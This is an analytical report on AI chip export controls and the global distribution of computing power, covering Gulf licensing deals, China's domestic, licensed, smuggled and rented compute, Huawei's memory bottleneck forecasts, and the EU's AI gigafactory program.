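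Companies with American headquarters don't need the license if the supplier reports each shipment to BIS, including the type and number of chips and where they end up. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia fairly easily, while a Malaysian company building a similar one has to apply for a license. Among data center projects outside the United States whose operator is known, American companies already account for most of the value, and this exemption gives them another advantage.

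When BIS reviews a license application, it considers how well the host country controls its own exports and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement. A government can improve its companies' chances of getting a license by helping the United States enforce its chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. The Vanguard USA also reports that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or sanctions on particular companies.

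### What the Gulf states obtained

Until 2025 the United States blocked large shipments of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China. Three governments have since obtained access, each on different terms.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia started with equal allowances. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, both backed by their governments, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

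On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes close American allies. G42, its subsidiary Core42, and approved American companies that build in the UAE no longer need a license for AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication, counts eight such American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon. The November rule kept this arrangement. Other buyers in the UAE need a license, but BIS presumes it will approve their applications. The new limits on serving Chinese customers apply even to the approved companies.

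G42 and Core42 will lose the exemption on April 6, 2027, unless they have become US companies by then or BIS decides otherwise. BIS hasn't defined what becoming a US company involves. It could mean a new headquarters, an American parent or different shareholders. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the companies.

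Saudi Arabia still has only a license, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. Park attributes the difference between Saudi Arabia and the UAE partly to defense ties and partly to enforcement, since BIS keeps an officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. Concern about China doesn't clearly explain the difference, because both countries have ties to China. Huawei runs a cloud business in Saudi Arabia, and Emirati state funds invest in China.

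Qatar's deal is the largest by number of chips. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to the country. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts their value at tens of billions of dollars ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Up to 200,000 will go to data centers in Qatar that American companies own, and the rest to the state-owned company QAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

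Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, 300,000 chips would equal 1.5% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is a lot for one small country. Nvidia's current chips are more than twice as fast, so the total could approach the roughly one million H100 equivalents that all Chinese companies together owned at that time.

### What the hosts gave in return

The UAE has invested heavily in American AI. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Core42 is expanding a data center in New York State from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. G42 also sold its holdings in Huawei, according to Park.

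It is hard to tell which of these were conditions for the chips and which were investments Abu Dhabi wanted to make anyway. An Abu Dhabi company paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. Before the November midterm elections, they said they would investigate if they won control of Congress, which they then won.

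Saudi Arabia offered American companies customers and sites for data centers. On the day of its approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center in the kingdom in partnership with Humain. Qatar's clearest concession is that two-thirds of the chips could go to American owners. Its sovereign wealth fund is also a known investor in Anthropic.

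Each host therefore gave up some control over the hardware, although to different degrees. American operators may run most of the new capacity in Qatar, so it would count toward compute sovereignty only in the weakest sense. A domestic operator would run the 100,000 chips for QAI, but Qatar would still depend on an American vendor to replace them.

### Announced, licensed and delivered chips

Reports about the Gulf often mix up plans, approvals and working data centers. The gaps between them are large.

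| | Announced | Licensed | Delivery and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 35,000 chips for G42 in 2025; no license needed for approved companies since July 2026 | First phase of Stargate UAE expected in December 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips for Humain; 500 MW site with xAI | 35,000 chips for Humain | About 27,000 chips planned in phases from late 2026 |
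| Qatar | 300,000 chips | 300,000 chips | Approved only in November 2026 |

Humain's license covered about 6% of the chips it said it wanted to buy, and its next step is even smaller. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain announced plans with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW of capacity, with large deployments from mid-2027.

If those two figures describe the same machines, each chip needs about 3.1 kilowatts, including cooling and everything else on the site. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 110 MW, and the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster would need more than 300,000. G42's 2025 license alone would have covered only about a tenth of the project, so the July exemption matters much more to the UAE than the original approval did.

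A power shortage could delay Qatar even with its chips approved. By the same ratio, 300,000 chips need about 930 MW, and the whole Middle East had only about 1 GW of data center capacity of all kinds in 2026. The property company JLL estimates that another 2.2 GW is under construction and 12 GW is in planning, according to EnterpriseAM. About four-fifths of the total is still only planned.

A license also doesn't require anyone to ship. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. It isn't clear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, the model these approvals covered. Approvals are best treated as an upper limit on how many chips a country will receive.

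### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iranian attacks have shown that data centers already in operation can also be lost. In March 2026, strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE and damaged two of the "zones" into which Amazon divides its data centers there. Amazon normally copies data between zones so that one can fail without any data being lost. In September, Amazon said it couldn't restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of the damaged zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain because it helped American military intelligence.

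Amazon can move its customers' work to its data centers in other countries. A government that runs its own data center for banking or public services has no such network to move its work to, the consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM. One possible solution is a "digital embassy", a backup abroad that stays under the home country's law. Estonia has kept copies of government databases in Luxembourg in this way since 2019. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet, and the host country would have to accept equipment that it can't inspect.

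Construction in the Gulf has continued. Security consultants put the cost of advanced protection at up to 5% of construction costs. If construction costs exclude the computing equipment, which is about 80% of an AI site's price, protection adds at most about 1% to the total. But fences and vehicle barriers don't stop missiles, and insurance against war damage costs far more. Park thinks it is reasonable to debate whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips.

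### Whether exports give Washington control

Supporters of exports argue that they tie other countries to American technology. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD have told the government their sales help national security. The companies were defending sales to China, where the argument is weakest. It is stronger in the Gulf, where the sites run American chips and much American software, and their owners will need new chips every few years to keep up. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the Gulf as deliberately making itself part of "America's global compute footprint".

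Opponents worry that once chips are abroad, a host government could seize them or let Chinese companies use them, and that Washington could do little beyond refusing the next shipment. Training a frontier model takes months, so a threat to withhold future chips may come too late. Several members of Congress want stricter controls and are trying to attach chip bills to the annual defense law.

American companies can also come to depend on their Gulf sites, a weakness in the argument about dependence that its supporters rarely discuss. Washington would then hesitate to cut those sites off, and its threat to do so would lose some of its force. Soliman expects that a change of party in Congress wouldn't reverse the policy because of a "lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf.

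American bargaining power also depends on whether buyers have an alternative. If the Gulf could easily get comparable chips from China, refusing to sell would mostly lose customers. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's current Blackwell chips for training. That gives Washington considerable bargaining power for now, so it could sell fewer chips or demand stricter terms without immediately losing these countries to Huawei.

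The case for exports therefore seems stronger when an American company operates the site, as with most of Qatar's allocation, because Washington can hold that company to its rules. For chips that go to a state-owned company such as QAI or Humain, control depends on inspections and the host's cooperation. The November rule requires the necessary records, but BIS will have to check whether they are accurate.

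### The threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump proposed almost the opposite of the Gulf policy. He told reporters that American companies should not build data centers in other countries and that the government would put "a tremendous tax" on those that did. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials. His reason was that "China will take all of them", but he didn't explain how.

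Trump also singled out a project in Finland and said his administration wouldn't allow it. He didn't name the company, but in September he had publicly objected to Google's plans there. Google intends to invest €13 billion in Finland over two years, partly in data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026). Trump said Google chose Finland because permits in the United States seemed too difficult, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). That explanation would fit the Carnegie model, in which a one-year delay is enough to put a US site behind a Finnish one.

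Trump gave no rate, starting date or legal basis for his proposed tax on U.S. companies that build data centers overseas. Congress has the constitutional power to tax, and Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that he didn't say whether he would ask for its approval. A tariff would be an odd substitute, because a data center in Finland isn't an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the president can't use the main emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a new tax law would need their votes. The White House's summary of the briefing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), repeated the promise to keep construction at home but didn't describe how it would work.

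Such a tax would penalize American companies that build abroad and leave foreign ones alone. Export licensing can stop a Malaysian or Saudi company from getting chips, while its exemptions make it easier for American companies to build abroad. Some work has to stay in or near the customer's country, so under the tax, foreign operators would probably take over some of the American companies' business. They might still use Nvidia chips, but Washington would lose the American operators it relies on to monitor how the chips are used.

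So far the administration's decisions have gone the other way. Three days after the threat, the Commerce Department approved the Qatar deal, with its 200,000 chips for American-owned data centers overseas. A week after that, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. But a company about to commit billions of dollars to a foreign site can't be sure which policy will last. The Carnegie figures for a US site suggest that waiting six months to find out could cost about 3.5% of the project's value.

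## How China obtains computing power

China is the main target of American export controls, but its companies still get computing power in four ways. They buy Chinese-made chips, import foreign chips under license, buy smuggled ones, and rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated each route separately to reach its total of 2.8 million H100e.

| Route | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
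|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These stocks built up over several years, mostly through 2025. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Alibaba's chip unit comes next, with about 70,000 H100e.

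### Why memory limits Chinese chipmaking

Chipmaking starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints its finest layers in several passes on older equipment. Using several passes takes longer, costs more and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

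The factory then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies were usable, compared with 90% of TSMC's. China can probably still make enough dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

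High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer than logic dies, and each AI chip needs several stacks of it. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory in eight 16 GB stacks. Huawei can't finish the chip without those stacks, however many logic dies it has. At the end of 2025, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM.

Huawei relied largely on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips if no stacks were wasted. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

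### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To get this figure, it estimated how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and which chips that memory would fit. The last column below converts the chips to H100e.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
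| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100e. More than 40% of it depends on foreign memory that Huawei can't legally replace.

The table also shows how Huawei has adapted its chips to the shortage. In the first stage of inference, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. In the second, it generates the answer piece by piece, which depends much more on fast memory. The 950PR is for the first stage, so it can use slower memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at the second.

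Both versions are slower than the older 910C. Huawei shrank the two logic dies in each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone-chip dies with an area of 137 square millimeters work. At the same density of defects, the share of larger dies that work is:

0.70^(area ÷ 137)

That gives yields of 18% for a 665-square-millimeter die and 35% for a 400-square-millimeter one. The real yields may differ, but at these rates the smaller die is about twice as likely to work. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer would produce about 3.3 times as many working dies.

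Nvidia should make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. It makes almost four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast:

(5.9 ÷ 1.5) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 26

Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, it reaches only 6%.

Rated speed somewhat understates how well Huawei's chips perform at inference, which also depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

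For training, Huawei's software widens the gap with Nvidia. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. However, the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now support large training runs, although probably at a higher cost.

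### The forecast to 2030

CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. The gap with Nvidia is the difference in usable memory multiplied by the difference in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

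2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would make roughly 120,000 H100e this way in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028, an increase of about eightfold. Its 2028 output would still be only 1% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's would grow more than fourfold from a far larger base. By 2028, the weaker chips would also limit Huawei nearly as much as the memory shortage.

More smuggled memory wouldn't close the gap. If Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic case for 2030 in which China produces 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

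Huawei's main plan for catching up after that is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with this design has 54% more transistors per square millimeter. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. By the yield formula above, about 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work, so only 1 to 2% of untested pairs would have two good dies. Testing dies before joining them would avoid some of this waste. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

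Several developments could overturn the forecast. China could build a working EUV machine earlier than expected, or Huawei could get LogicFolding into large chips ahead of schedule. AI models that need less memory bandwidth would let Huawei use more of the slower memory that China already makes in volume, although Nvidia would benefit from them too. Ascend's software could also improve quickly if Chinese developers have to use the chips and report the problems they find.

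The forecast is also less certain after 2030. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, includes the argument that China could overtake the United States in the 2030s if it masters EUV while American companies run short of electricity. Epoch AI's estimates don't rule this out, since most of them stop in 2028.

### Licensed imports

The H20 was the most successful of the chips Nvidia designed for China under the American controls, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. Each has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 for inference. The figure of 460,000 H100e for the licensed route therefore understates how useful these chips are.

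The United States began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Beijing then restricted imports, and sales didn't recover.

President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, in December 2025. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.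 The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Trump never approved Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips for China.

The 879,000 chips that Washington approved by May 2026 would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year, but most never reached Chinese data centers. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

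On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the previous quarter. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, which fits the small deliveries but not the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded the sales of those 600,000 in other quarters, or not yet recorded them.

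For now, American policy allows H200 sales under license, but Beijing limits imports and Nvidia isn't shipping the chips. Licensed imports therefore add little to China's computing power, and either government could keep it that way on its own.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI combined two estimates based on different evidence.

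Epoch AI's estimate counts chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China. It adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, for a total of about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting chips. In the other, chips appear to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to press reports. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

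Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for these doubts, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e really arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they detect a tenth, and below 200,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates across this range possible, with a median of about a quarter, and estimates a total of 530,000 H100e.

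The other estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips isn't illegal. Journalists have counted sellers and asked them how many chips they handle. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

The two estimates are close, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations became public. ChinaTalk's cumulative total is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were older models.

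No comparable estimate covers 2026. Recent prosecutions have probably disrupted some smuggling, but the November limits on renting computing power abroad give Chinese companies another reason to buy smuggled chips.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, but until recently they could rent as many as they could pay for. Some of the deals are public. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion contract that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan, and a Shanghai startup, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Since a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Tencent's contract alone provides as much computing power as almost 38,000 H100s, nearly half that of Huawei's large site at Horinger.

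*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates lower and upper bounds for the amount Chinese companies rent. The lower bound, 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound, about 9 million H100e, is what remains of the world's 20 million after subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity that American AI developers already use. King thinks the real number is probably near the lower bound. ChinaTalk's estimate is not much higher, at about 1 million H100e. The largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance.

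Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. This seems mistaken, since a developer in Beijing can start and monitor a training run in Malaysia without slowing it down. A company that rents many small groups of chips in different countries would have more trouble.

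The November rule on remote access threatens this route. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, that would buy 1.1 to 1.55 million chips, or well over 2 million H100e. This overstates the number of chips, because some of the revenue would come from networking equipment, but it still suggests that Chinese companies were about to rent far more chips than before. Kress expects Nvidia's total revenue not to fall, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

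Chinese companies might also rent chips inside the United States. The new rule doesn't cover this, because a sale from one American company to another within the country isn't an export. Tan thinks some of this renting already happens, though less than abroad, because Chinese companies know Washington can watch them more easily on American soil. If the rule closes foreign sites to them, American ones could become more attractive.

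### Electricity, planning and the Horinger site

China's shortage of chips is clearest at its large data centers. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and currently the world's largest. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than 1.1 million H100e, which is more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

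Construction speed doesn't seem to limit Horinger. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. That took 20 months, compared with the 24 months the Carnegie model assumes for a US site. Epoch AI tracks the site with satellite images, which show the cooling equipment and sometimes whether the fans are turning. Epoch expects the site to have 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

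Huawei's older chips make the Horinger site expensive. It cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, compared with about $50,000 for Amazon's New Carlisle site. Horinger's computing equipment alone needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while the whole New Carlisle site, including cooling, needs about 1.6.

China's ample power supply makes inefficient chips more practical and lets new data centers open without the long waits for a grid connection that American companies face. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. Electricity can't replace missing chips, but it would become a much larger advantage if China obtained them, because China would have the power to run them.

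The government also plans where data centers go. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, launched in 2022, directs computing work from the crowded coastal provinces to inland regions with more land and energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large data centers and 60 centers specifically for AI by 2023. These counts are a poor measure of capacity, since a center may have few advanced chips.

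*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 EFLOPS of AI computing power in China in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, so the total equals about 800,000 H100 chips. A ChinaTalk reader later cited a government speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of the year. If that figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, which adds up domestic, licensed and smuggled chips. Officials may count older or idle equipment, however, so the two totals could be close partly by chance.

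### Whether controls slow China or speed up its chip industry

People debating export controls often confuse two kinds of restriction. Limits on selling AI chips to China help Huawei because its customers have fewer alternatives, while limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hurt Huawei because they make it harder to produce chips for those customers. A government could keep either kind of restriction and drop the other.

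McGuire argues for keeping both. He wrote soon after Trump approved H200 sales to China, a decision that partly reflected fears that Huawei was becoming a serious rival to Nvidia. To test whether they were justified, he assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and millions more in the next two years. Even then, he projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, in line with McGuire's extreme assumption. Huawei had made more chips than most analysts expected, using a lot of foreign silicon and memory, but it was still far behind Nvidia.

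He also calculated what China would gain from unrestricted sales. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028. If four companies had shared them equally, each could have built a data center almost three times the size of the largest one then operating. Epoch AI similarly concludes that export controls have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" without stopping it.

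Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. He argued that American companies shouldn't hand such a large market to their Chinese competitors, and called doing so "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, and the revenue from those chips pays for American research. Without Nvidia chips, the developers have to get Huawei's chips to work. Huang had a financial interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI, which is much more favorable to controls, also accepts that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei chips could help the company improve its software.

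Other critics argue, as Tan describes, that Washington can cut off cloud access only once, so it should wait until the threat is more serious. Critics also worry that China will retaliate. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, and it restricted rare earth exports after the United States expanded its controls in 2025. Beijing has also promised countermeasures against the November rule, but hasn't said what they will be.

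The critics can point to changes in China's AI chip market. Nvidia once held about 90% of it, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some.

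China wanted its own chips before the US export controls. Blablová and Rahman note that a Chinese government plan from 2017 named hardware as a weakness in the country's AI industry, five years before the United States restricted AI chips. The controls may have made the effort to make them more urgent, but some version of it would have happened anyway.

When Washington relaxed its control on the H200, China could choose how to respond, which provided an unusual test of Huang's argument that American sales keep China dependent. Beijing held back most of the chips even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. This weakens the argument, at least for now. Years of controls may have already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and selling freely from 2022 might have worked better, but that doesn't support selling more today.

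The result also counts against McGuire's view that China was refusing the H20 mainly to get permission for better chips, because Beijing restricted those chips too when permission came. China may still be holding out for Blackwell, but a real preference for domestic chips now seems the simpler explanation.

Huawei's production in 2027 will provide better evidence about the controls on memory. Once its stockpile of foreign memory is gone, Huawei will have to replace the memory used in about 330,000 H100e of its 2026 output. If production falls or stalls, the controls are still working. If it keeps growing with Chinese memory, China is overcoming them faster than Epoch AI expected. Neither result would show whether CXMT expanded because of the controls, since demand for AI memory is growing everywhere.

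Comparing the stages of chipmaking could help show whether export controls speed up China's self-sufficiency. If they do, Chinese companies should be catching up fastest where the controls are strictest. So far they are furthest behind in lithography, where the controls are strict, and strongest in packaging, where they can still buy most of the equipment. In 2025, the Chinese share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of machines for joining stacked dies, rose from 27% in the first half to 45% in the fourth quarter. The comparison isn't proof, because lithography is also much harder to master, but it suggests that controls on equipment have delayed China more than they have helped it.

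## How Europe is trying to catch up

The European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The EU's main response is a plan to help companies build as many as seven very large data centers, which it calls AI gigafactories. It announced the plan in February 2025 and had not chosen any sites by the end of November 2026.

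### Why Europe has so little

ASML, Europe's strongest company in the chip industry, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, but it sells them to manufacturers that are mostly in Asia and the United States. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on other regions for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Control over ASML's exports lets Europe deny machines to others, but it doesn't give Europe chips or computers of its own.

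Europe also lacks the large cloud companies that buy most AI chips. The European Commission's proposal for the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Three companies from outside the EU now have more than 70%. The fall came before the AI boom, so Europe entered it without a company that could pay for a giant data center out of its own cash flow.

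Phillips-Robins and colleagues mainly blame delay. In June 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received the first expressions of interest in its gigafactories. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, and the Commission was still preparing its call for bids. But slow construction can't explain the whole gap. In the Carnegie model, a Finnish site is worth almost as much as an American one, yet the United States has at least fifteen times as much AI compute as the entire EU. The companies with the money to build were American, and they seem to have built mostly at home.

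### The gigafactory program so far

The Commission expected four or five applicants for AI gigafactories but received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, by Carnegie's count. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, put the number at 77, for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The EU needed more than a year to turn this interest into a formal competition.

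The AI gigafactory competition was supposed to begin around the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, later planned it for "February 2026 or later". EuroHPC JU first needed the legal power to support gigafactories, which Regulation 2026/150 granted at the start of 2026. The call for bids opened on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12 (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

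Nobody had submitted a bid for the AI gigafactories by October 22, when Brussels moved the deadline to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids alone means little. EuroHPC later gave bidders for medium-sized sites until February 4, 2027, because some governments hadn't finished approving their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On November 25, it moved the deadline for large sites to December 30, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

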